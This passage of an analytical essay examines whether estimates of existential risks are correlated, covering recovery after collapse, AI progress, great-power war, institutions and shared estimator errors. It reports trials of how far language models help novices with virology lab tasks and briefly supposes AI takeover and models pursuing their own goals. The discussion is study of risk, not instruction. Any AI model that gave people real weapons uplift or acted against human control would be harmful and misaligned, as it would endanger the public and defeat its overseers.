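A commenter on the essay asked whether friction and the annual risk are related. For example, a society with few non-renewable resources might have to become more sustainable, which could make collapse less likely. Or leftover nuclear weapons might make progress slower and another collapse more likely. The essay's author replied that it is probably fine to treat the two as independent. To check this with the table, suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.3%, and friction is equally likely to be 1.4 or 4. The next civilisation's average chance of success is 57% if the two are independent, 54% if high risk always goes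 with high friction, and 61% if high risk always goes with low friction. These differences of three or four points are small compared with our uncertainty about friction, so treating the two as independent seems reasonable.

A recovered civilisation may also have to develop AI again. The essay's author asks in the comments whether developing benign AI once would be strong evidence that a later society would succeed too. AI lowers v only if the later civilisation handles it worse than we would. If AI is equally dangerous both times, it reduces both civilisations' chances in the same proportion, so v doesn't change. It does reduce how much value a collapse destroys in absolute terms, since the civilisation that collapsed might have lost everything to AI anyway.

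### Worse values after recovery

A later civilisation could survive every danger and still create a worse future than ours would have. In January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi argued in *Against Maxipok* that this kind of loss can matter as much as extinction. Maxipok is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

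In their main counterexample, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and governments could remove the risk by forming a strong world government. This would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government, even though it has the lower expected value. If a future in which humanity survives without it is worth 1, the expected value is 0.95 with the world government and 0.99 without it.

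With the same 5% reduction (v = 0.95), the expected loss from nuclear war in the example rises from 0.25% to 0.49% when r is 95%, but only from 3% to 3.1% when r is 40%. For someone optimistic about recovery, slightly worse values would add about as much to the expected loss as the chance of never recovering.

MacAskill and Assadi say that the case for Maxipok depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy. It holds that, whatever we do, the future will almost certainly be either extremely good or close to worthless, with little in between. They consider three arguments for it:

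- Any society that is good enough may eventually find its way to the best possible form. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care.
- There may be an upper limit to how good the future can be, and most surviving civilisations might come close to it. But there is probably no similar limit to how bad things can get, so futures could still vary widely on the negative side.
- The best uses of resources may be so much better than the rest that every other use is nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi think this could be true but would not bet on it.

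They also argue that different groups may divide up the resources of space, in which case the value of the future would depend on how much each group controlled and could lie anywhere between the extremes. Finally, they argue that someone unsure whether Dichotomy holds should expect some intermediate futures. The full Forethought paper admits that this last argument is too quick, because Dichotomy could still dominate the average if the best futures are much better when it is true.

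Even if Dichotomy is true, the chance of recovery is not all that matters, because a recovered civilisation might be less likely than ours to reach one of the very good futures. In that case, v would be the ratio of the two civilisations' chances of reaching one.

Writers disagree about whether values would get worse. In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) quotes MacAskill, who expects that a culture after a catastrophe would be less cooperative, less trusting and less open-minded, and Nick Beckstead, who worried that a catastrophe could strengthen authoritarian regimes relative to open societies. OscarD thinks both are too confident and expects values to be about as good as before.

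OscarD's argument is partly geographical. A nuclear war would badly damage China and Russia as well as the United States and Europe. Australia, New Zealand and southern South America would probably suffer least, and these places are unusually democratic. Looters might do best at first, but over several years communities that cooperate would probably survive better. If rebuilding took decades or centuries, people might also remember democracy and want it back.

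OscarD agrees with MacAskill, however, that the new civilisation would probably be less democratic than today's world, because democracy is unusually common now. To estimate how often democracy arises, OscarD used a list of 74 civilisations compiled by the AI model Claude and found about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and Tlaxcala in Mexico. OscarD checked only the borderline cases by hand and calls the evidence weak. A commenter on *Odds of recovering values after collapse* recalls an argument for the opposite conclusion. If our values are about average for what history could have produced, and survivors kept some of them, their descendants would start from a better position than people did in 1000 BC and might end up with better values than ours.

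Some of this uncertainty is shared between different causes of collapse. How easily democracy arises matters after any collapse, whereas the argument about which countries would survive applies mainly to nuclear war. Even a temporary decline in values could have permanent effects. In a comment on OscarD's post, Denkenberger warned that worse values could shape AGI and then become locked in. People who recovered from a collapse would therefore need to regain good values before they built AGI.

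### If another species rebuilds

Even human extinction might not end civilisation on Earth. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that if humans die out but most other mammals do not, there is more than a 50% chance that another species will eventually build a civilisation. If that doesn't happen, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens will settle our part of the universe.

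If both chances are exactly 50%, another civilisation replaces ours 75% of the time, with another species doing so 50% of the time and aliens 25%. If that civilisation is as valuable as ours would have been, preventing human extinction is worth 75% less than it seems, which matches MacAskill's example. But the replacement could be much better or much worse than humanity, and we have hardly any evidence either way.

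Under the definition used here, human extinction is an existential catastrophe whatever evolves afterwards. *Beyond Existential Risk* instead defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", so human extinction might not count as an existential catastrophe if a successor species did well.

Several risks also share uncertainty about the chance that another intelligent species would replace us. That chance reduces the loss from a virus that kills only humans, or from a nuclear war that most mammals survive, more than the loss from an asteroid impact that kills most large animals. In a comment under *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, the author guesses that a new intelligent species would take 10 to 100 million years to emerge if most mammals died out. The author also doubts that fossil fuels would have replenished by then, so a shortage that stopped humans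 from recovering might also stop the new species.

After an AI takeover, another species might have no chance to replace us. MacAskill expects that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. The loss from a takeover therefore depends on how valuable the AI civilisation would be compared with ours, which is a different question from whether apes or raccoons could replace us. Here too, our uncertainty about AI is largely separate from our uncertainty about pandemics.

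### Recovering more than once

Uncertainty about r has a much larger effect if civilisation collapses repeatedly. Suppose r is the same after every collapse, and we think it is equally likely to be 95% or 40%. The chance of recovering twice in a row is 90% in the first case and 16% in the second, so our overall estimate should be 53%. Squaring the mean of 67.5% gives only 46%.

| Collapses in a row | Chance of recovering from all of them | Mean chance multiplied by itself |
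|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 53% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 31% |
| 5 | 39% | 14% |
| 10 | 30% | 2% |

The gap after two collapses is the variance of r, 7.6 percentage points. In the first example, the same variance changed the total risk by only 0.015 points because it was multiplied by the small chance of two collapses. Here the collapses have already happened, so the variance is not multiplied by that chance.

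The two estimates differ because one recovery is evidence that recovery is easy. After one success, the probability that r is 95% rises from 50% to 70%, and the chance of recovering next time rises from 67.5% to 79%. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* discusses a more extreme case, in which humanity reaches its hundredth civilisation without dying out or settling other stars. We should then conclude that both outcomes are very unlikely for any single civilisation. The author decided that the models should not anticipate such updates, since we have to make decisions with the information we have now. But the 53% uses only present information, so someone who thinks the two values of r are equally likely should believe it today.

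The effect is smaller when collapse is not certain. In the reduced model of repeated collapse described earlier, where each civilisation has a 50% chance of reaching the stars and a 40% chance of collapse, the chance of eventual success is 0.5/(1 − 0.4r). This is 81% if r is 95% and 60% if r is 40%. The average of the two is 70%, while putting the mean of r into the formula gives 68%. If each civilisation instead had a 15% chance of reaching the stars, a 5% chance of extinction and an 80% chance of collapse, the average would be 42%, while using the mean of r would give 33%. The error is larger in this case because humanity would typically need several recoveries before it succeeded.

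These calculations assume that r never changes. If resources run down, r may fall with each collapse, as in the decay model. Suppose the chance of recovery halves after the first collapse, whatever its starting value. The chance of recovering twice is then 27%, while multiplying the means gives 23%. Both are much lower than before, but accounting for the shared uncertainty still raises the estimate by about a sixth.

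Lasting environmental damage also matters more over many attempts. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* points out that if humanity had hundreds of attempts, harm that reduced the chance of success in each by a few tenths of a percentage point could add up to a large loss. With 200 attempts and a 1% chance of success each time, humanity would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If pollution or a changed climate lowered the chance per attempt to 0.7%, the overall chance would fall to 75%.

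## AI progress, war and institutions as causes shared by several risks

Uncertainty about recovery gives little reason to link the risks of AI takeover and pandemics, since people could not rebuild under a permanent takeover. But the two risks may share other causes, in which case Moss was too quick to suggest that uncertainties about doom from AI and from pandemics are probably unrelated.

Ord explained his 10% estimate of existential risk from AI in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He gave about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity in the next 100 years, and a 20% chance that humanity will then lose control of its future.

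If we learned that keeping control was twice as hard as Ord thought, the AI risk would rise to 20%, and our estimate for pandemics would hardly change. The AI risk would also rise to 20% if we learned that such a system was certain to arrive, but then we should probably revise the pandemic estimate too, because very capable AI would change how easily people can make a dangerous virus, detect it and treat it. So Moss's claim is reasonable for the difficulty of controlling AI, but much less reasonable for the speed of AI progress.

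AI progress could raise or lower the risk from pandemics, because it may help some people make biological weapons and help others defend against them. The later advanced AI arrives, the longer the world is exposed to pandemics and other risks beforehand.

### How much AI helps people make biological weapons

Very few people want to cause a pandemic, and most of those who do would not know how. The number of people who could cause one was already growing as biological techniques became easier to copy. Ord argued in 2024 that large language models speed up this growth. As more people gain the ability, it becomes more likely that one of them also has the motive.

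Researchers call the extra ability that AI gives a person "uplift", and written tests suggest that it could be large. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the best model in the Virology Capabilities Test correctly answered 43.8% of questions about laboratory problems, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities. But these tests can't show whether an untrained person could put the model's advice into practice.

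Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models ran without their usual safety filters, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

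| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, although the difference in growing cells comes close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell-growing difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

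The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it on the core tasks, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out some of the work a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

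The result's implications for later models depend on why AI helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people needed to see how to handle cells and equipment. If hands-on skill was the main obstacle, better text might not help much. But when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models, they found that the models often gave wrong advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) also reports that models from 2026 are more accurate. (Christopher Rodriguez, who led this analysis, is not the Rodriguez who studied collapse.) To the extent that bad advice was the problem, uplift should grow as the models improve.

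Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also doubt that inexperience offers much protection, arguing that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. This is informed opinion based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, rather than the result of a trial.

AI helps more with work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices using them. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests, and everyone knew whether they had AI, so the exact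 multiple is somewhat uncertain.

Other trials vary just as much. A comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes an OpenAI study of 100 people from 2024, which found at most mild uplift, and a later trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

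The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer trial in which novices had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either the new model Beam or an existing one, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The developers concluded that neither model gives novices material help, though they acknowledged that the sample was small and included a significant outlier. Participants used only their assigned model, so comparing the two groups doesn't show how much either model adds to an ordinary internet search.

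Most of these trials studied novices, who may not be the people AI helps most. In June 2026 Anthropic assessed its own model Claude Mythos 5 and judged that, without safeguards, it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company treated the model as having reached its CB-1 level, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In July Anthropic also placed its model Claude Opus 5 at CB-1.

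According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, could also operate specialised biological models for novices and let experts test far more designs. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* ("AI makes biological weapons easier to develop") reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists outside the United States tried to use AI for worrying work, including research on making human viruses more infectious. The company closed their accounts.

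### From uplift to the risk of an epidemic

Turning uplift into a probability takes judgement about what the trials leave out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

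Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk is now about 1.5%.

Yet a later group of forecasters gave a very different number from that one. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about almost the same risk before the laboratory trial's results were out, and the median was again 0.3%. Most had overestimated how much AI would help the novices. Once they knew the result, the median among the 65 who answered again fell to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without.

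The two surveys covered different people, so their results do not contradict each other. But they suggest that forecasters may exaggerate how much they would change their minds. Both groups agreed that more capable AI means a higher risk of a human-caused epidemic. If it also means a higher risk of AI takeover, our uncertainty about the two risks is positively correlated.

### How much AI helps the defence

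Rapid AI progress could also lower the risk of pandemics. When Ord wrote *The precipice*, biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins. DeepMind has since published 200 million structures predicted by its AI system AlphaFold. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 made a method for copying DNA 79 times more efficient. Faster laboratory work could help develop vaccines, but it could also help a weapons programme.

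Some technologies favour the defence more clearly. Ord singles out better indoor air and metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. A laboratory that sequences waste water could notice a new virus spreading before anyone has symptoms. Both technologies can work without advance knowledge of a particular disease, and they are of little use to an attacker. AI could help interpret the samples. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the company Radical Numerics claims to have a model that can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens.

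Governments have begun to pay for such work. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports. The lab is meant to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

Nobody has measured how far any of this reduces the risk of an epidemic. The closest estimate covers restrictions on misuse. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With safeguards on the AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%, still above the 0.3% baseline. In the experts' view, then, these measures would remove most, but not all, of the risk AI adds. For AI to reduce the risk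 overall, it would have to help improve detection, vaccines or treatment.

If faster AI progress raised the risk of takeover while lowering the risk of a pandemic, the correlation between the two risks would be negative. Uncertainty about how careful AI companies will be makes the two risks rise and fall together, because a company that monitors its models closely may be better both at preventing misuse that could cause a pandemic and at noticing that a model is pursuing goals of its own.

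### How the date of advanced AI affects other risks

Forecasts of when AI will match people at nearly all intellectual work range from the next few years to the second half of the century. Ord estimates a 50% chance that nobody will create something more intelligent than humanity in the next 100 years.

The date matters because other risks accumulate in the meantime. If the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic stays at 0.3%, the chance of at least one in n years is

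1 − 0.997ⁿ

This is 1.5% over 5 years and 8.6% over 30. The estimate covers epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, and very few of those would be existential catastrophes.

Advanced AI is probably more dangerous if it arrives early, because researchers have less time to learn how to control it. In the table, it is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 30, and the risk of takeover is 15% if it arrives early and 5% if it arrives late. These figures are invented, and they average to Ord's 10%. The table gives the chance of a large epidemic over the next 30 years under four assumptions about what early AI does. If AI arrives late, the annual risk of an epidemic stays at 0.3%.

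| Annual risk of an epidemic if AI arrives early | Chance with early AI | Chance with late AI | Covariance with takeover risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% for 5 years, then none | 1.5% | 8.6% | −0.18 |
| 1.5% for 5 years, then none | 7.3% | 8.6% | −0.03 |
| 0.3% for 5 years, then 0.1% | 3.9% | 8.6% | −0.12 |
| 1.5% for all 30 years | 36% | 8.6% | +0.70 |

In the first two rows, the arrival of advanced AI ends the danger of epidemics. That might happen because people use AI to stop every outbreak, or because AI takes over and human attackers no longer matter. If AI arrives early, there is less time for an epidemic to happen first. Even if AI progress raises the annual risk to 1.5% in the years before then, early arrival still slightly lowers the total risk. It raises the total risk only if the annual risk exceeds about 1.8%, six times the baseline.

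In the last row, AI helps attackers and the danger never ends, so early AI makes both risks much higher. Even the sign of the correlation therefore depends on what happens after advanced AI arrives, which is the part we know least about.

The covariances would be far smaller for existential catastrophes. If one in 50 of these epidemics were existential, the largest covariance would be less than 0.02 percentage points. Moss's product rule would then give almost exactly the right total, although its assumption of independence would be false.

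The date when advanced AI arrives also connects risks that have nothing to do with AI. If advanced AI would end the danger from nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, they all have more time to happen if it arrives late. Learning that AI is further away should then raise our estimates for these risks together, while probably lowering our estimate for AI takeover. However, there is no direct evidence that advanced AI would end any of these dangers.

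### Great-power war

A war between the world's most powerful countries could make several catastrophes more likely. Ord calls something that increases existential risk in this way a risk factor. He measures a risk factor by how much the total risk would fall if the factor were removed and everything else stayed the same.

In 2020 he roughly estimated that eliminating the risk of great-power war would reduce total existential risk by a tenth. With a total risk of one in six, that is a reduction of one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. He puts the risk from nuclear war at only 0.1 percentage points, so nearly all of the reduction would have to come from other risks. He told Wiblin and colleagues that countries at peace would cooperate more and build fewer weapons.

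War could affect the risk of engineered pandemics through state weapons programmes, which have far more resources than terrorists. Fear of an enemy can encourage such programmes even when the enemy is trying to ban the weapons. The Japanese programme that used plague against China in the Second World War was inspired by a treaty against biological weapons, on the reasoning that anything Western powers wanted to outlaw must be especially effective.

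The main danger with AI is that developers may cut corners on safety because they fear a rival will build advanced AI first. Ord wrote in 2024 that this competition had spread from a few laboratories to the largest companies on Earth. Governments at war, or expecting war, would have an even stronger reason to hurry. But a war might also delay advanced AI by destroying chip factories and power stations. War therefore probably raises AI risk, though this is less certain than its effect on nuclear risk.

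The next table shows one set of invented figures that fits Ord's estimates. In this example, the chance of a great-power war is 20%, and the three risks are independent once we know whether the war happens.

| Risk | Without a war | With a war | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2.9% | 5% | 3.3% |
| AI | 8.75% | 15% | 10% |
| At least one | 11.4% | 19.7% | 13.0% |

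Preventing the war would lower the total risk from 13.0% to 11.4%, a fall of about 1.65 percentage points. This is about 60 times the error in the total from treating the three risks as independent, which is less than 0.03 points.

Most of this dependence would remain even if we knew exactly how likely the war was. It is mainly event dependence, because the war itself changes the other risks. Suppose the chance of war is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The average is still 20%, and each pair of risks has the same covariance as before. Only a sixteenth of that covariance comes from uncertainty about the chance of war, and the rest comes from the war itself.

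Ord's estimate of a tenth is one person's guess about an imaginary button, and he says it is impossible to be precise. There is better evidence that tension between great powers has increased. In *The precipice*, Ord had called war between them almost unthinkable this decade. By 2024, Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia was about to expire, and he thought nuclear arsenals would probably grow. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also withdrawn from the field.

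### Climate change and overlapping risk factors

Climate change is also a risk factor, and Ord thinks it matters mainly because of the strain it puts on governments. Coping with it takes money and attention away from other problems, and disputes over it make countries less willing to cooperate. He guessed in 2020 that it adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to existential risk in this way. He also thought that ordinary levels of climate change might raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth. On his own estimates of those risks, that would add about 1.2 percentage points, slightly above the top of his range, so these numbers are rough.

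Ord was less concerned about extreme climate change and a pandemic striking together. If two independent events each have a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000, so he thought such pairs were unlikely to pose a large risk unless they were strongly correlated. A mild stress that is almost certain to occur and makes the largest risks slightly worse can easily matter more. Ord added that few people had tried to estimate the numbers and that he could be wrong. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge think climate change is a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of such indirect effects and the possibility of collapse.

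The contributions of different risk factors can't simply be added together. If tension over climate change is dangerous mainly because it could lead to war, then removing the tension reduces risk little once the war has been prevented. Measuring the two factors separately and adding the results would count the same reduction twice.

### The competence of institutions

The competence of governments and international bodies is a shared factor because they have to deal with every large risk, and bad governance can weaken the defences against several catastrophes at once, as an earlier example showed. Ord calls the opposite of a risk factor a security factor, and *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes one of his examples, strong institutions for avoiding existential risk.

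Covid-19 tested institutions. When the pandemic began, Ord had a very high opinion of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but he concluded that they had not lived up to it. He mentions that they may have lost skills they had not needed for decades. He had also expected people to unite against a clear danger, but they did so for only a few months before old political divisions returned. After the pandemic, Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next one.

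A simple calculation suggests that a poor response to a pandemic should make us slightly more worried about AI. Suppose governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent in general. Competent ones have a 30% chance of handling a pandemic badly, and incompetent ones a 70% chance. After a bad response, the probability that they are incompetent rises from 50% to 70%. If the risk from AI is 6% under competent governments and 14% under incompetent ones, our estimate of that risk should rise from 10% to 11.6%. As in the example of the good and the bad world, only our information has changed.

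The calculation assumes that competence is a single quality, but the pandemic gave us reason to doubt this. According to Ord, experts had expected a Covid-19 vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within a year. A country may be good at funding vaccines and bad at closing borders, and we can't infer much from either about whether its officials understand AI. The more competence differs from one field to another, the weaker the link between the risks.

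Some failures do recur across fields. In 2007 the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British laboratory through a badly maintained pipe. Inspectors renewed the laboratory's licence after repairs, and two weeks later the virus leaked again. In 2020 the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. But institutions can also learn. Kennedy and Khrushchev found it so hard to communicate during the Cuban missile crisis that they later set up a direct line between their governments.

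These cases make it plausible that incompetence raises nuclear, biological and AI risk together. But they are anecdotes, and people who write about existential risk have good reason to collect failures, so we can't tell from these cases how strong the correlation is.

### How easy destruction becomes

The astronomer Carl Sagan worried in the 1980s that humanity's power was growing faster than its wisdom. Ord agrees, and doubts that our institutions have improved nearly as fast as our technology. How dangerous this is depends on how much skill and money it will take to cause a catastrophe, which nobody can determine by studying institutions alone.

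In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because they require materials that are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built them from common household items.

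Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, and the world can't reliably solve problems that require all countries to cooperate. There are also always a few people who would cause destruction if they could. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, so a devastated civilisation might still recover.

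A small calculation shows why the ease of destruction matters so much. Suppose each person able to attempt a catastrophic attack has a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others.

| People able to attempt an attack | Chance of at least one attempt in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

If new technology lets a hundred times as many people try to cause a catastrophe, the risk grows almost as fast until it becomes very large. The same few people might use a virus, an AI system or something not yet invented. Our uncertainty about their number, and about how easy future technologies will be to misuse, therefore makes the risks from engineered pandemics, the misuse of AI and the unforeseen risks in Ord's table positively correlated. The correlation hardly extends to asteroids and supervolcanoes, since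 human technology does not make these more likely.

The link to AI takeover is weaker. AI systems might take control because nobody knows how to give them the right goals, even if every other technology is easy to police. But if powerful AI becomes cheap to build, more people can build it carelessly, which also makes takeover harder to prevent.

There is little direct evidence for or against the hypothesis. We have survived every invention so far, but that is only limited evidence about new kinds of invention. Dangers can also take a long time to recognise. Nuclear weapons existed from 1945, but scientists did not think of nuclear winter until the early 1980s, and Ord notes that the idea came partly from studying dust storms on Mars.

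The trial by Hong and colleagues provides a little evidence about biology. Without help from AI, 5 of 76 novices completed all three core tasks in eight weeks. That rate is low, but the novices had almost no experience and no instructions. However, they had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the steps into a complete project.

Competent institutions matter much more if the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense. In the table, governments that stopped 90% of attempts would cut the chance that at least one succeeds from 63% to about 10% if a million people could make the attempt, but only from 0.1% to 0.01% if a thousand could. The two shared factors therefore reinforce each other, and the worst case combines easy destruction with weak governments.

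The same government powers that prevent an engineered pandemic could help a regime stay in power forever. Bostrom considers extremely effective policing, with surveillance of almost everyone, as one way to survive a black ball, and he recognises that a government could abuse it. MacAskill and Assadi's example of a world government that removes the threat of bioweapons involves a similar trade-off. Uncertainty about how powerful governments will become therefore makes the risks of extinction and permanent dystopia move in opposite directions, though both count towards total existential risk.

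## Why estimates of different risks may share their errors

AI progress, war and weak governments could increase several existential risks at once. Estimates of those risks can also be too high or too low together because the same people made them, using the same methods and evidence.

Aird (2020) collected published estimates of existential risk in a public database and warned that the entries are "unlikely to be very independent". Many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures or discussed the subject at length. For example, Dave Denkenberger built a model in which the risk of nuclear war reduces humanity's long-term potential by about 0.29% each year. One input came from a survey sent to 31 researchers, seven of whom replied, including Denkenberger. Anders Sandberg then adapted the model and got 0.051%. The database lists both estimates, but they don't come from separate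 investigations.

Estimates that share their errors contain less information than their number suggests. Suppose we have n estimates of one risk. Their errors all have the same variance, and any two of them have a correlation coefficient of ρ. The average is then only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. For 20 estimates and a ρ of 0.5, this is 1.9. Adding a thousand more of the same kind would still not bring it up to 2.

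That problem arises when many people estimate one risk. When we compare several risks, the same person has often estimated all of them, as in these examples from the database.

| Estimator | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 3% | 0.1% | Existential catastrophe by 2120 |
| Participants at a 2008 conference (median) | 5% | 2% | 1% | Extinction by 2100 |
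| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 0–10% | 0.0001% | 0.005% | Extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years |
| Fodor, 2020 | 0.05% | 0.0002% | – | Existential catastrophe (AI) or extinction (pandemic) within 100 years |

James Fodor's estimates are 200 times lower than Ord's for AI and 15,000 times lower for engineered pandemics. But Fodor was replying to Ord, considered only one way that AI could cause a catastrophe, and asked readers not to take the numbers very seriously. The conference participants' estimates were half of Ord's for AI but ten times his for nuclear war, even though they counted only extinction. So these estimators do not differ only in how worried they are about risks in general, and there are too few of them to measure a correlation.

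### Shared methods and starting points

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They found that no single method was best and that researchers on existential risk often cite poorly made estimates when sounder ones exist. For instance, one widely cited estimate of the frequency of supervolcanic eruptions seems pessimistic to many volcanologists. Researchers who build on a poorly made estimate carry its error into their own work.

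The same method can also produce similar errors in estimates for unrelated hazards. To estimate the chance of a disaster larger than any on record, researchers often assume that large and small disasters follow one mathematical pattern. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks, and Riley assumed one for solar flares. Extreme events are much more likely under a power law than under a bell curve. If power laws overstate the chance of the largest events, both estimates are too high.

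But people can use the same method and still disagree. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on more dangerous forms of influenza. Their results differed by a factor of more than ten million because they chose different inputs.

Estimators may also want to avoid looking foolish. Martin Hellman, who estimated the risk of nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events, openly chose his evidence to avoid appearing "alarmist". Someone with that worry would have the same reason to lower an estimate for pandemics or AI.

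Estimates of many risks could also share an error if they assume that people will go on reducing risks about as much as they do now. Beard and colleagues suspect that this assumption generally makes estimates too high, because it leaves out future technology and better government. They add that economic growth could instead make the world more fragile, in which case the estimates would be too low.

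Starting beliefs matter more in this field than in most because there is so little evidence to correct them. One source is the doomsday argument, which reasons from our position in human history. If we are unlikely to be among the first 5% of all the humans who will ever live, then the number of people still to come is probably less than 19 times the number born so far. Depending on the version and its assumptions, writers have used the argument to support estimates ranging from a less than 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years to a 20% chance within a century. If a forecaster starts with a total risk like this and divides it among the possible causes, an error in the total affects the estimate for each cause.

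### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast several risks and try to persuade each other. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biology. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants worked in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages.

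Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the tournament's organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, accurate short-term forecasts and accurate guesses about what other participants would say, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The organisers defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. A permanent collapse with a million survivors would therefore count as a catastrophe but not as extinction.

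| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The figures for engineered pathogens come from a survey held after the tournament, because funders worried that discussing the question in teams could spread dangerous information.

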